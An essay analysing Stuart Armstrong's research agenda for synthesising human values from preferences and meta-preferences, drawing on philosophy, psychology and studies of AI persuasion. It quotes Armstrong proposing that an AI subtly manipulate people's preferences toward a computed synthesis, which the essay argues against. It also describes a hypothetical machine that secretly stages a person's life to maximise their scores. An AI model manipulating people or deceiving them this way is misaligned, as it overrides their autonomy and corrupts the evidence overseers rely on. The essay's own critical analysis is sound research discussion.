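Someone who valued simplicity above everything might now adopt the total view and accept the consequences. In Armstrong's synthesis, the preference for simplicity gives the total view only some extra weight, because the mere addition argument fails for someone with egalitarian preferences, and this person is partly egalitarian. The person's particular judgements contribute a separate utility function that mostly favours the worst off. The machine adds this function to the total view and the egalitarian preferences. The result favours worlds with both high total well-being and high equality, but accepts a little more inequality in return for a large gain in total well-being or for the worst off.

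Armstrong is very reluctant to discard a preference altogether, because keeping a weak one makes little difference to most decisions, and he thinks most AI catastrophes would involve goals that are too simple. One commenter replied that adding preferences together doesn't protect the weak ones. If every value keeps rising in proportion to the resources spent on it, the best plan is to spend everything on the value with the highest return. Armstrong agreed that a soft minimum would be better than a sum.

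He also conceded that his choice of arguments was somewhat arbitrary. He had picked ones prominent to him and to philosophers in the field, and someone who met different arguments first might have ended up with different weights.

### A joint score

By 2022 Armstrong was thinking about the choice from the other direction, starting with the candidates instead of the person's many small preferences. He told AXRP that the most obvious way to choose was to score every candidate on several criteria at once and look for the best total. His criteria were simplicity, not reversing for no reason, and compatibility with the person's estimated meta-preferences. Here is how it might work, with invented penalties:

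| Candidate | Complexity | Unexplained reversal | Conflict with meta-preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pleasant feeling | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| B: endorsed life | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| B until 2100, then its opposite | 5 | 10 | 8 | 23 |

B wins because it has the lowest total. Without the column for meta-preferences, A would win on simplicity. If that column counted for half as much, A and B would tie at 4.5, so someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts.

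This method chooses the single candidate with the lowest joint score, whereas the 2019 synthesis procedure keeps all the candidates at reduced weights. Unlike the 2019 procedure, it also lets a designer write some of the criteria by hand. Armstrong thinks designers often put their own values into such rules without noticing. For example, a programmer may tell a filter that articles in the form of lists are probably clickbait. This rule contains a value judgement, though it sounds technical, because "clickbait" means something that attracts attention in a way that isn't good for people. A rule against unexplained reversals would also be a value judgement, though one that almost everybody shares.

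Armstrong did not say how a machine would measure compatibility with meta-preferences. He mentioned extending ordinary preferences first and then fitting them to the meta-preferences, or extending the meta-preferences first and then fitting the ordinary ones to them, but he did not know which order would work better. In November 2019, *Ultra-simplified research agenda* had said only that researchers would need to deal with meta-preferences "somehow".

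### The difficult step comes earlier

When Armstrong published the agenda, he wrote that standard machine learning should already be able to turn partial preferences into full ones that rank every possible world. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often comments on Armstrong's work, did not see how. Dai values positive conscious experiences but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. Dai considered this a very hard philosophical problem, which people try to solve by doing philosophy, and saw no reason to expect standard machine learning to solve it.

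Armstrong replied that the problem belonged to an earlier part of the agenda, symbol grounding, which means working out what a person's mental symbols refer to. He agreed that machine learning could not yet do this. He also wondered whether partial preferences had to cover every possible world before the machine combined them.

He grounds symbols by testing what they predict. If a pattern of brain activity represents rabbits, it should help to predict whether there is a rabbit nearby, or whether the person is about to talk about rabbits. This test makes sense for rabbits because someone can check the answer, but there is no agreed way to check whether an unfamiliar physical system is conscious. The test also can't separate A from B, because a pattern of brain activity that predicts one in ordinary life will also predict the other.

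Moving the problem to an earlier step is a reasonable way to organise the method, and Armstrong never claimed to have solved it. But it means the machine must extend the person's concepts in several ways before meta-preferences can adjust any weights. If the best extension is not among these candidates, even a sound meta-preference can make things worse.

Suppose the machine has a third option, Z, in which it secretly stages the person's whole life, with actors as friends and fake successes. The person would be horrified to find out, but never will. They feel good and endorse their life, so Z scores 9 on both A and B. With the original weights, Z scores 9.0 and the improved ordinary life 6.3. The meta-preference against illusion then doubles B's weight, which raises the scores to 11.7 and 8.4 and increases Z's lead from 2.7 to 3.3.

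The machine needs another candidate, such as a life the person would endorse if they knew the truth about it, because changing the weights of A and B cannot separate actual endorsement from informed endorsement. Z scores 0 on this candidate, and the ordinary life still scores 7. Suppose B's original weight is divided equally between actual and informed endorsement, and the meta-preference adds its 0.3 to informed endorsement alone. Z now scores 7.65 and the ordinary life 8.4, so the machine chooses the ordinary life.

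Meta-preferences may help a little with finding such distinctions. Armstrong points out that someone who wishes to be free of bias must have some idea of what bias is, and a machine could use that idea to sort their other preferences. Similarly, a machine that understood what the person meant by "illusion" might recognize the staged life as an illusion and split B accordingly. That would take a good grasp of "illusion", a concept that may itself splinter.

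### Learning how people want to deliberate

Some researchers would prefer a machine to learn how people want to settle such questions, and then settle them that way. A participant in another online discussion understood this to be the view of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, after talking to him about it. In population ethics, for example, the machine would learn what kind of moral deliberation a person endorses, carry it out and act on the result, rather than try to infer the person's views from scattered reactions.

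The advantage of this approach over reweighting is that deliberation can produce new candidates. Someone thinking about the staged life would soon see that endorsing a life differs from endorsing it with full knowledge.

Armstrong's procedure allows some deliberation, because a person can have a meta-preference for deliberating. Dai tested this with the example of William MacAskill, a moral philosopher who tries to work out his values by doing philosophy. Extracting MacAskill's meta-preferences correctly would seem to require a machine that had learned to do philosophy. Armstrong answered that one could run a simulation of MacAskill until it was satisfied with its own method. He thought his system would more probably produce something MacAskill could see the point of but would find rather ad hoc. Armstrong calls such a result adequate and does not aim for more.

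Many philosophers aim for reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises their principles and judgements until the two agree. Armstrong limits deliberation more tightly because, as he told the Future of Life Institute, this equilibrium is very easy to achieve by having extremely simple preferences, or none that matter much, and a person could drift a long way from where they began before reaching it. He also limits meta-preferences such as "if a long theory convinces me, I want to believe it", because they would allow the prolonged persuasion that one-step hypotheticals are meant to prevent.

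Dai was more worried about fixing people's values too early. Dai wrote that many people seem to have terrible meta-preferences, and that a scheme that applied them now could lock in the results before anyone understood how to do philosophy well. Armstrong said that in those cases he would give more weight to people's ordinary preferences. That may often be wise, but it means the designer, not the person, decides when a meta-preference is too bad to follow. Learning to deliberate does not avoid this problem because, as another participant in that discussion observed, somebody eventually has to hand control to a framework or a method of reflection that they chose in advance.

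## Do people have such meta-preferences, and do they hold steady?

The synthesis works only if people have meta-preferences for a machine to find, and if those meta-preferences stay much the same from one week to the next and when the question is reworded. Philosophers and psychologists have studied preferences about preferences for decades, but mostly in people who want to overcome an addiction or improve their character. They have rarely asked anyone how a word like "happiness" should apply to things nobody has encountered yet.

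### Wanting to want something else

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack a desire. He thought many animals have first-order desires but only humans form second-order ones. His best-known example compares two addicts who crave the same drug. One also wants not to act on the craving. The other doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, and Frankfurt calls him a "wanton". Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* adds that someone can be wanton about one particular thing. A person could therefore have firm views about their smoking and none about whether a lasting dream should satisfy them.

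Richard Jeffrey, a decision theorist, put the idea into symbols in 1974. If *x* ≻ *y* means that someone prefers *x* to *y*, a smoker who wishes she could give up has both of these preferences:

smoke ≻ abstain

(abstain ≻ smoke) ≻ (smoke ≻ abstain)

The problem with this notation is that, on some plausible assumptions, a minimally rational person must prefer the preferences she already has. Roughly, if she prefers smoking after weighing everything she cares about, including her lungs, she should be glad of a preference that leads her to smoke. Otherwise, she never preferred smoking overall and merely has a strong craving, and her wish to stop may be an ordinary preference for health that conflicts with the craving.

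Armstrong's partial preferences avoid part of this problem, because each covers so little that a person can easily have several that conflict. But his machine still has to distinguish them from meta-preferences, and something like the dislike of illusion is hard to classify as one or the other.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen approached meta-preferences through moral judgement. Understanding Society's *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that John Harsanyi had given each person two orderings of the options, one ethical and one subjective. Sen thought this was an advance, but it gave no basis for choosing when the two conflicted. In 1977 he proposed a ranking of rankings. Someone might rank ways of travelling by comfort and also by harm, and then rank the second list above the first as a guide to how to live.

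This is close to what Armstrong needs. Pleasant feeling (A) and an endorsed life (B) each give a ranking of all the outcomes, so a person who placed B's ranking above A's would have chosen between the candidates. But Sen described a structure that people need in order to express moral judgements, and did not claim that they already have a complete one.

Even a genuine meta-preference may not have the role that Armstrong gives it. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that second-order preferences do not override first-order ones, and matter only for actions that would change or maintain a person's first-order preferences. The smoker's wish would give her a reason to join a programme for quitting, but no extra reason to refuse a cigarette that would make no difference to her habit. Similarly, a wish not to be satisfied by illusion would be a reason to help someone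 care more about an endorsed life. Armstrong's procedure instead raises the weight of B at once, as if the person already cared more about such a life. The paper is about what it is rational for people to do themselves, so a designer could accept its argument and still want a machine to respect such wishes, though that would be the designer's decision.

Elijah Millgram doubts that people can acquire preferences at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts his example of a car salesman who makes himself like the useless extras his company sells, because liking them helps him at work. After he loses the job, a dealer offers him a car with all the extras, but he remembers why he came to like them and doesn't act on the preference. Millgram concludes that the preference was never genuine. If a machine gave someone the preferences they wished for, that person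 might also remember where the preferences came from and not act on them.

### Most people want to be different

Surveys leave little doubt that people have wishes about their own character. Hudson and Roberts's *Goals to change personality traits* (2014) developed a questionnaire about such wishes over four studies and found that the vast majority of people want to change something. The wishes follow the "big five" traits psychologists use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. According to Hudson et al. (2018), about 85 to 95 per cent of people want to change each trait in the socially desirable direction. *Personality Change*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, gives 87 to 97 per cent for the 2014 survey. The most common wish was to be more emotionally stable, and fewer people wanted to change how agreeable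 they were.

The wish extends beyond students. In a sample of 6,800 adults aged 18 to 70, at least 78 per cent of people at every age wanted to increase each of the five traits. Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, asked 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults about 24 strengths of character, such as kindness, gratitude and perseverance. On average, participants wanted more of all 24.

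That result probably overstates how many people want to change. Someone who reads a list of admirable qualities and says they would like more of each may have wanted them already, or may just see no reason to say no. When researchers asked 13,278 college students in 55 countries and Hong Kong whether they were currently trying to change their personalities, about 60 per cent said yes. Trying is more demanding than wanting, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the 60 per cent figure is probably a better guide to how many people want to change enough to act on it.

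Evidence is mixed on whether people achieve the personality changes they want. In the two 16-week experiments in *Volitional personality trait change* (2015), people who said at the start that they wanted more of a trait tended to report increases in it and in the daily behaviour that goes with it. The University of Arizona's *Want to Change Your Personality?* reports a study in which the psychologist Erica Baranski and her colleagues asked people to describe in their own words what they wanted to change. About 360 college students answered again after six months, and a group from the general population after a year, but neither group had achieved its goals. Hudson et al. likewise found that wanting to change was not enough to produce change.

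People can sincerely wish to go to bed earlier and still fail to do it. But a machine that relies on people's stated wishes needs some way to tell a wish from a belief about what one ought to wish, and people usually give the same survey answer in either case. Someone who agrees with "I would prefer not to want cigarettes" may mean exactly that, or may mean "cigarettes are bad for me", which is a belief about cigarettes.

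The surveys also suggest where the wishes come from. Sun and Goodwin's *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* asked 800 people how much they wanted to change various traits in themselves, and asked 958 people who knew them well how much they wanted to see those traits change. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits such as anxiety and productiveness, even after allowing for how much of each trait the person already had. Gander and Wagner found that a strength's connection with well-being predicted how much people wanted more of it, while its moral value did not. *What's in It for Me?* (2025), which reports four studies with nearly a thousand participants in Britain, traced the low priority of moral traits to beliefs about how much improving them would reduce well-being.

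Many of these meta-preferences may therefore serve an ordinary preference for feeling better. Suppose someone wants to be calmer because anxiety is unpleasant. If a machine choosing between A and B treated that wish as independent evidence of what happiness should mean, it would count the preference for pleasant feeling twice.

A more basic limitation is that all these wishes concern what sort of person to be. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) likewise described higher-order attitudes as people observing themselves from a distance and wanting to stay as they are or change. Armstrong also notes in his 2019 agenda that people often phrase meta-preferences as preferences about their identity, such as "I want to be more generous". A machine can't easily infer from such a wish what generosity requires in a world where nobody lacks anything, and wanting to be happier doesn't settle whether the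 dream would count.

### The letter and the purpose of a rule

Experiments on rules come closer to the question. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Lon Fuller replied with the case of a working army truck that a group wants to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. In ordinary parks, the things people call vehicles are also the things that make noise and endanger children. The truck is a vehicle that does neither, so the rule could now be read as banning either vehicles or things that make noise and endanger children.

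Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, tested whether people interpret a rule by its text or its purpose, using cases where an act could violate one without the other. For example, an ambulance in the park breaks the text of Hart's rule, while a very loud portable speaker might defeat its purpose without being a vehicle. Participants used both text and purpose to decide whether someone had broken a rule, but text had more influence overall. Purpose influenced them more under conditions that encouraged spontaneous judgements, while they kept more closely to the text under conditions that encouraged analysis.

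Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022) extended the work to 15 countries in *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism*, with 5,794 participants across all their studies. People generally followed the letter of a rule over its spirit, but the strength of this tendency varied markedly between countries. Legal experts followed the letter more than other people did. In one experiment, giving pairs of players an incentive to choose the same interpretation without communicating made them follow the literal meaning more closely.

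These are the best experiments available on how people extend a form of words to awkward cases, and they show that people do have habits of extension, though it is less clear that these habits are meta-preferences. Someone can think that the ambulance driver broke the rule and still think that rules shouldn't be applied that way. The coordination experiment also suggests that people follow the letter of a rule because strangers can agree on it. A person deciding what their own happiness should consist of has much less need to agree with strangers. Also, nobody introduced the word "happiness" for a purpose, whereas the makers of a park rule could explain what it was for.

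If the habits did carry over to values, the difference between answers given in spontaneous and analytic conditions would complicate Armstrong's procedure, which collects first reactions to brief questions. Those reactions may favour purpose more than the same person's considered answers would, and the experiments don't show which of the two is the person's real view.

### Ten films

When Armstrong ranked ten Star Wars films, he was certain that *The Empire Strikes Back* was the best and *The Phantom Menace* the worst. He had to make up most of the order in between, and he thought he would have ranked the films quite differently in another mood. He took this to support his view that a machine has to construct a person's preferences and cannot simply discover them.

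The meta-preferences worried him more. He had found three possible ones: he didn't want his ranking to go in circles, he preferred criteria he could defend, and he hoped to show that *Revenge of the Sith* was not a bad film. The second had influenced his ranking partly without his noticing. He suspected the third was an ordinary preference, and it had no effect because the film lost almost every comparison. He wrote that if the category of meta-preference was unclear, that part of the agenda needed improvement.

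His preference for defensible criteria is closer to a view about how to extend a concept than anything in the personality surveys is. But it was stronger because he knew he would publish the list. He liked *The Rise of Skywalker* enough to put it above *A New Hope*, but ranked it lower because he felt he couldn't justify that order to himself or to others. A machine that questioned him in private might have found a weaker meta-preference and a different order.

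One commenter doubted that people have systematic meta-preferences. On this view, preferences exist only at the moment of a decision and show at most some statistical regularity. A single ranking of films can't settle that, but the person who designed the procedure had trouble identifying his own meta-preferences even when thinking carefully about an easy subject.

### Do the answers hold steady?

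Not every change of mind counts against a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they believe it prevents cavities. If they stop believing this, they may well stop preferring fluoride toothpaste. A machine could reasonably follow such a change, or could have predicted it by correcting the belief. Changes are worrying when they come from something irrelevant, such as the order of the questions.

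People's broad aims are fairly steady. Psychologists followed 251 people from age 18 to 40 and found that their personality traits and major life goals were moderately to highly stable. Those who cared more about money or family than their peers did when they were in college still tended to in middle age, although life goals weakened somewhat on average.

People's answers to particular moral questions can be less steady. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) asked 160 people to rate on paper how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, which were general principles for some participants and current controversies for others. When participants turned the page over, a hidden patch of glue on the back of the clipboard pulled away part of the sheet and revealed new wording for two statements. Someone who had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might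 harm the innocent now seemed to have agreed that it can't be.

The experimenters then asked the participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their answers. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one of the two reversals, and about half argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before. This is called choice blindness. Some participants may have misread a statement or been too polite to object, but neither explains very well why they argued so fluently.

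The arguments can also have lasting effects. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of trick with political opinions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their opinions had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those the researchers had asked to give reasons.

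Expertise doesn't seem to stop the order of cases from affecting people's judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, 2012) gave moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some of the dilemmas concerned the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that causing harm as a side effect is sometimes permissible when causing the same harm as a means would not be. The standard examples are diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, where the death is a side effect, and pushing someone in front of the trolley to stop it, where the harm is a means.

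The order affected all three groups to a similar extent. Afterwards, the researchers asked the philosophers whether they endorsed the general principles behind the cases, and the order had substantially influenced those answers too. This is the most troubling result for meta-preferences, because the natural way to deal with unstable reactions to cases is to consult the person's principles, and here the principles changed with the order of the cases. A machine might likewise obtain a different principle from someone depending on whether it showed them the lasting dream or the secretly staged life first.

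### Persuasion by machines

A machine that talks to people about their values can influence them much more directly than the accidental influences and simple tricks in these experiments. For *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl had 767 Americans judge a trolley dilemma after reading advice from ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Participants' judgements tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, yet 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgement without it.

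For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Both did more than tailoring the arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are probably not an upper limit.

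Persuasion can also leave people with better beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a conversation with a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had chosen by about 20 per cent on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. A critic could check the model's claims in these conversations against the facts, but there is no similar check on whether a conversation did someone good if it persuaded them that only feelings matter.

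None of these experiments measured meta-preferences. But a newly formed view about lasting dreams is probably no harder to shift than an opinion on a political issue that someone has heard argued for years.

### When the question makes the preference

Armstrong acknowledged this danger in the agenda, where he said that merely asking a question can steer people's thinking and create partial preferences where none existed, and that longer interactions can create more extreme ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of incomplete preferences distinguishes two kinds of gap. Some gaps can be filled in only one way. They usually exist because the person hasn't yet reflected or lacks information, and a good question uncovers an answer that was already implicit. Other gaps can be filled in several ways, and it is undetermined which way the person will go. If someone's view of the dream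 has a gap of the second kind, any question that gets an answer has partly created that answer.

One-step hypotheticals remove part of the problem. The machine treats every question as the first, so the order of separate questions, which shifted the philosophers' principles, can't affect the answers. Short questions also leave no time for prolonged persuasion.

The wording of each question still matters. Suppose "Should your happiness be real?" gets an answer that would add 0.3 to the weight of B, while "Should anyone else decide whether your pleasure counts?" gets one that would take 0.1 away. Both are short and ordinary, and both might come up within a week. If a share *s* of the week's hypotheticals resemble the first question and the rest resemble the second, the average effect on B is

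0.3*s* − 0.1(1 − *s*) = 0.4*s* − 0.1

B started with a weight of 0.3, and the improved ordinary life beats the dream once that weight passes 0.4. The ordinary life therefore wins only if the average effect exceeds 0.1, which happens when *s* is more than one half. The numbers are invented, but whoever decides which events could plausibly happen in a week would be deciding between the dream and the ordinary life, even though the person's dispositions would be the same either way.

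Armstrong suggests averaging a person's preferences over a period of time. He notes that a short period gives too much weight to momentary urges, while a long one gives preferences more time to drift or be manipulated.

One could object that the method achieves stability by leaving out reflection. Most people have never compared A with B, so they would probably need more than one question to form a meta-preference worth following. Excluding long arguments keeps out bad influences, but it also keeps out useful ones, such as a friend who asks whether they would still want the dream if their children were outside it.

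Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later work partly supports Armstrong's position. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording on their answers. The effects were also no smaller among participants who knew the problem or reported already having a stable opinion. A short delay is a weak substitute for months of thought or a conversation with someone who disagrees. Still, anyone who prefers reflection to first reactions has to show that reflection makes answers steadier, and this experiment gives no sign that it does.

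A commenter on the agenda argued, more radically, that once a designer has fixed a method for learning values and a way of modelling the person, there are no "actual preferences" left for the machine to check its answer against. It can only try to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong preferred to say that people have no consistent preferences, and that the machine should look for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties. On either description, a steady answer is not evidence of a correct one, because a badly chosen set of questions could give the same result every week.

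No published study appears to have asked the same people, on several occasions and in different words, how they want a value such as happiness to extend to cases where its familiar features no longer occur together. Such a study would also need to check whether the answers predict what those people say about cases they haven't yet seen. Someone who says that happiness must be real, but then accepts three pleasant illusions out of four, gives the machine little guidance. Existing studies cover related matters, such as whether the traits people want change over months and whether their political opinions change over a week. These studies give reasons to doubt that meta-preferences about extending a value are stable, but they don't show how unstable they would be.

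### "This is what you really prefer"

Even if a machine overcame these problems and produced a good synthesis of someone's values, the person might reject it. Armstrong points out that people tend to reject values just because others impose them. He compares this to a preference for rejecting the result of any synthesis process, which he thinks nearly everyone has to a small degree. If a machine announced "this is what you really prefer", people would almost inevitably answer "no!", and he says it isn't at all clear what should happen then.

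He suggests treating the objection as one about method. People often care about how something happens as well as the result, so someone may object to being handed their values without objecting to the values themselves. In that case, it could help if the machine drafted a utility function and refined it in further conversations with the person, so that they had a part in making it.

Armstrong adds that if the designers were confident that the result was fairly safe, they might want the AI to "subtly manipulate the human's preferences towards it". When a reader asked why, Armstrong replied that people's preferences are inconsistent, so someone who hears a machine's account of them is likely to insist on a slightly different version, and the manipulation would compensate for this impulse to rebel. Another reader asked why the machine shouldn't just let people change their utility function when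 they wanted to, since they might learn in time that changing it on a whim did them no good. This reader argued that if people discovered the manipulation, they would trust the machine less and rebel more.

The second reader's proposal seems better, and not only because people might find out about the manipulation. Most people strongly prefer not to be manipulated, and an honest synthesis would have to include that preference. Manipulation would also destroy the evidence that the synthesis was right. Many participants in the choice blindness experiments sincerely defended answers they had never given, so a person's agreement is weak evidence if a machine nudged them into it. Part of Armstrong's own agenda is to remove a questioner's incentive to influence what it is supposed to learn, and manipulating people into agreeing would bring that influence back at the last step.

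It also assumes that the person says "no" merely out of rebelliousness. Sometimes that will be true, but a person shown a draft of their values might also refuse it because it gives the staged life a higher score than the real one. A machine that had learned to soften such refusals would lose its best chance of finding the mistake.

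## Do meta-preferences fix one answer?

A person can have clear and stable meta-preferences without having settled how to extend "happiness". Their meta-preferences may favour different ways of extending it, and few people have a view about how much each meta-preference should count.

### A number nobody has

In the earlier example, a dislike of illusion doubled the weight of an endorsed life, candidate B, from 0.3 to 0.6. Pleasant feeling, candidate A, kept its weight of 0.7, and the improved ordinary life beat the lasting dream by 8.4 to 7.0. Now suppose the same person also wants their values to be simple. Pleasant feeling is the simpler candidate, so the machine multiplies A's weight by some number *m*:

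Dream: 0.7*m* × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 7*m*

Ordinary life: 0.7*m* × 6 + 0.6 × 7 = 4.2*m* + 4.2

The dream scores higher than the ordinary life when 7*m* is greater than 4.2*m* + 4.2, or when *m* is above 1.5. At 1.4 the ordinary life leads by 10.08 to 9.8, and at 1.6 the dream leads by 11.2 to 10.92. Someone can sincerely want simple values without having an opinion on whether simplicity should make a preference count 1.4 or 1.6 times as much.

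Armstrong would like such weights to match the trade-offs people make. People often trade money against comfort, so a machine could learn those weights from their choices. But hardly anyone has given up part of one value to make the whole set tidier, so the machine would find few examples of that trade-off to learn from.

A third meta-preference might help. Armstrong notes that if a person would give the same answer whenever asked about a particular contradiction, the machine could use that answer. Suppose the person always says that avoiding illusion matters more than simplicity. If meta-preferences add to weights, the dislike of illusion adds 0.3 to B, so simplicity must add less than 0.3 to A. This keeps A's weight below 1.0, and the ordinary life wins. If meta-preferences multiply weights, the dislike of illusion multiplies B by 2, so *m* must be less than 2. The dream still wins for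 any *m* between 1.5 and 2, so the person's answer doesn't settle the matter under this method.

Some people want the final utility function itself to be simple. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes people who prefer pure total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, to a mixture that is 99.99 per cent total utilitarianism. Someone like that would want A alone or B alone, not a weighted mix of the two. Under the 2019 agenda, people can ask for simple preferences to count for more, but they can't ask for the final utility function to be simple.

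### Which meta-preference goes first?

Meta-preferences can also be about one another or themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is a simple preference, so it would strengthen itself if simple preferences got extra weight. "I want my values to stay complex" is simple too, and could undermine itself.

*Resolving human values* prevents the most direct loops by ignoring any support a value gives itself. To deal with longer loops, it puts the values in some order and lets each one change only the values after it. It then repeats this for every possible order and averages the results.

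Suppose a wish for simple values has a weight of 0.5, a wish for complex values has a weight of 0.4, and each fully opposes the other. The machine adds to A whatever weight the wish for simplicity has left. If more than 0.35 is left, A's weight exceeds 1.05 and the dream wins.

| Order | Weight of simplicity | Weight of complexity | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity first | 0.5 | 0 | dream |
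| Complexity first | 0.1 | 0.4 | ordinary life |
| Average of both orders | 0.3 | 0.2 | ordinary life |

The 2019 agenda relies instead on a fixed order, in which each meta-preference refers only to those below it. Neither wish in this example is naturally above the other, so somebody has to choose the order. Averaging avoids that choice, but it treats all orders as equally good, and a philosopher who wants higher-order principles to count for more would disagree. Armstrong told readers they could skip the mathematics of the averaging method because it contained no real insight. Its purpose was to ensure the procedure always gave an answer.

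A different kind of loop arises when someone wants to agree with the values the machine computes for them. Suppose the machine predicts that the person is equally likely to end up caring about something a great deal or not at all. It gives that value a moderate weight, which will be wrong either way. The person's wish to agree then gives the machine a reason to steer them towards caring a moderate amount. Armstrong observed that the person might find this dubious.

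### When "illusion" splinters

People state meta-preferences in concepts that they learned in ordinary life, such as "simple", "bias" and "illusion". These can splinter as well.

The victim of a confidence trick has a false belief, and what they seem to experience isn't really happening. Someone who enters the lasting dream knowingly, and remembers throughout that it is a dream, believes nothing false, but the events they experience aren't happening either. If "illusion" means false belief, the dream is not an illusion, so B's weight stays at 0.3 and the dream wins 7.0 to 6.3. If it means experience that doesn't match the world, B's weight rises to 0.6 and the ordinary life wins. A further meta-preference about how to extend "illusion" could settle this, but the person would have to state that meta-preference in familiar words too.

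The value of *m* depends on a concept in the same way. In a language with a single feature for "endorses their life", B may be no more complex than A. The wish for simplicity would then give A no advantage, and *m* would be 1.

*Resolving human values* describes a case where a concept fails completely. A person believes that humans have souls and pigs don't, so it is acceptable to eat pigs but wrong to defile the human body with liposuction. If they stop believing in souls, they could replace "soul" with "a mind that can think and suffer", and give up eating pigs. They could decide that without souls there is nothing to defile, and accept liposuction. Or they could keep both old judgements and defend them as natural and traditional. Armstrong would have the machine predict which of these the person would do. The answer then comes from a forecast about the person, because their original principle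 supports all three outcomes.

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke, discussing Wittgenstein, raised a more general problem about following rules. In his example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic asks how they know that they always meant addition by "plus". They might have meant "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum they have done so far fits both. If they reply that they were following a rule, such as counting the two groups together, the sceptic can ask what they meant by "counting".

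Kripke's problem resembles Goodman's "grue", but it concerns what a person meant rather than what to expect from the world. Kripke's problem also affects Armstrong's answer to Filan about the blockchain, that people would say they don't want their values to flip, because "Don't reverse my values" is another rule that somebody has to interpret. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", a person who goes on valuing green emeralds has had their values flip.

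Armstrong also suggested on AXRP that strange extensions would largely cancel out, because for every version of a value that reverses, another grows stronger. Filan objected that a value and its opposite average to zero. Suppose someone has always valued something at 1. If "still 1" and "now −1" get equal weight, the average is 0. Adding "now 3" with the same weight brings the average back to 1, but somebody has to decide that −1 and 3 are equally plausible. Armstrong would base that judgement on simplicity and on the fact that other human values don't reverse in this way.

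In practice, nobody worries about quus, because people who have learned to add apply addition to new numbers in the same way. On one reading of Wittgenstein, following a rule correctly just means conforming to such a shared practice. Shared practice may be enough to settle addition and the blockchain case, but it doesn't settle the case of the knowing dreamer, because people disagree about it.

Charlie Steiner, who wrote *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, expects such disagreement to be common. In the discussion below the post, Steiner says that people who agree on all everyday cases can reach very different conclusions about trolley problems or visions of utopia. For example, one person may want to be healthy and another may want their organs to stay roughly as they are. Today they would ask a doctor for the same things, but if the technology existed, the first might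 be happy to become a cyborg. Steiner adds that examples never fully determine how to extrapolate from them, and that the rest has to come from the system's design and training.

### A regress of levels

If people need meta-preferences to settle conflicts between preferences, they may need further ones to settle conflicts between meta-preferences, and so on without end. Moral uncertainty raises a similar problem, because someone who is unsure which moral theory is right may also be unsure how to act on that uncertainty. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, argues that designers face the same regress if they try to avoid arbitrary choices when people disagree about which moral decisions a machine should make. Robinson finds the existing ways to stop the regress either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and proposes a new strategy.

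Armstrong stops the regress at his fixed starting method, which meta-preferences can then modify. This stopping point is easy to implement but somewhat arbitrary. He would let meta-preferences determine more of the method if someone found a way that always reached an answer and didn't strengthen some preferences through feedback.

Some philosophers stop the regress early. Brian Weatherson denies that there is a right or wrong way to respond to uncertainty about norms. Christian Tarsney holds that a decision is justified if the person is, in some sense, trying their best to do the right thing. Either view may reassure a person, but neither gives a machine the value it needs for *m*.

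The economist Philip Trammell showed that a regress can have a definite result even though it has no last level. He considers a person who is unsure how good an act is and how to deal with that uncertainty. In one example, the person is equally confident in two theories. One takes the average of the possible values, and the other, which is more cautious, takes the midpoint between the average and the lowest value. The theories give different answers, so the person applies both theories to those two answers, then to the next two, and so on.

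Trammell's subject is the value of acts, but the same arithmetic works for *m*. Suppose the person thinks *m* is equally likely to be 1 or 2:

| Level | Average | Cautious theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.375 | 1.313 |
| 3 | 1.344 | 1.328 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both columns approach 4/3, or about 1.33. This limit is below 1.5, so the ordinary life wins without anyone having to pick a level at which to stop.

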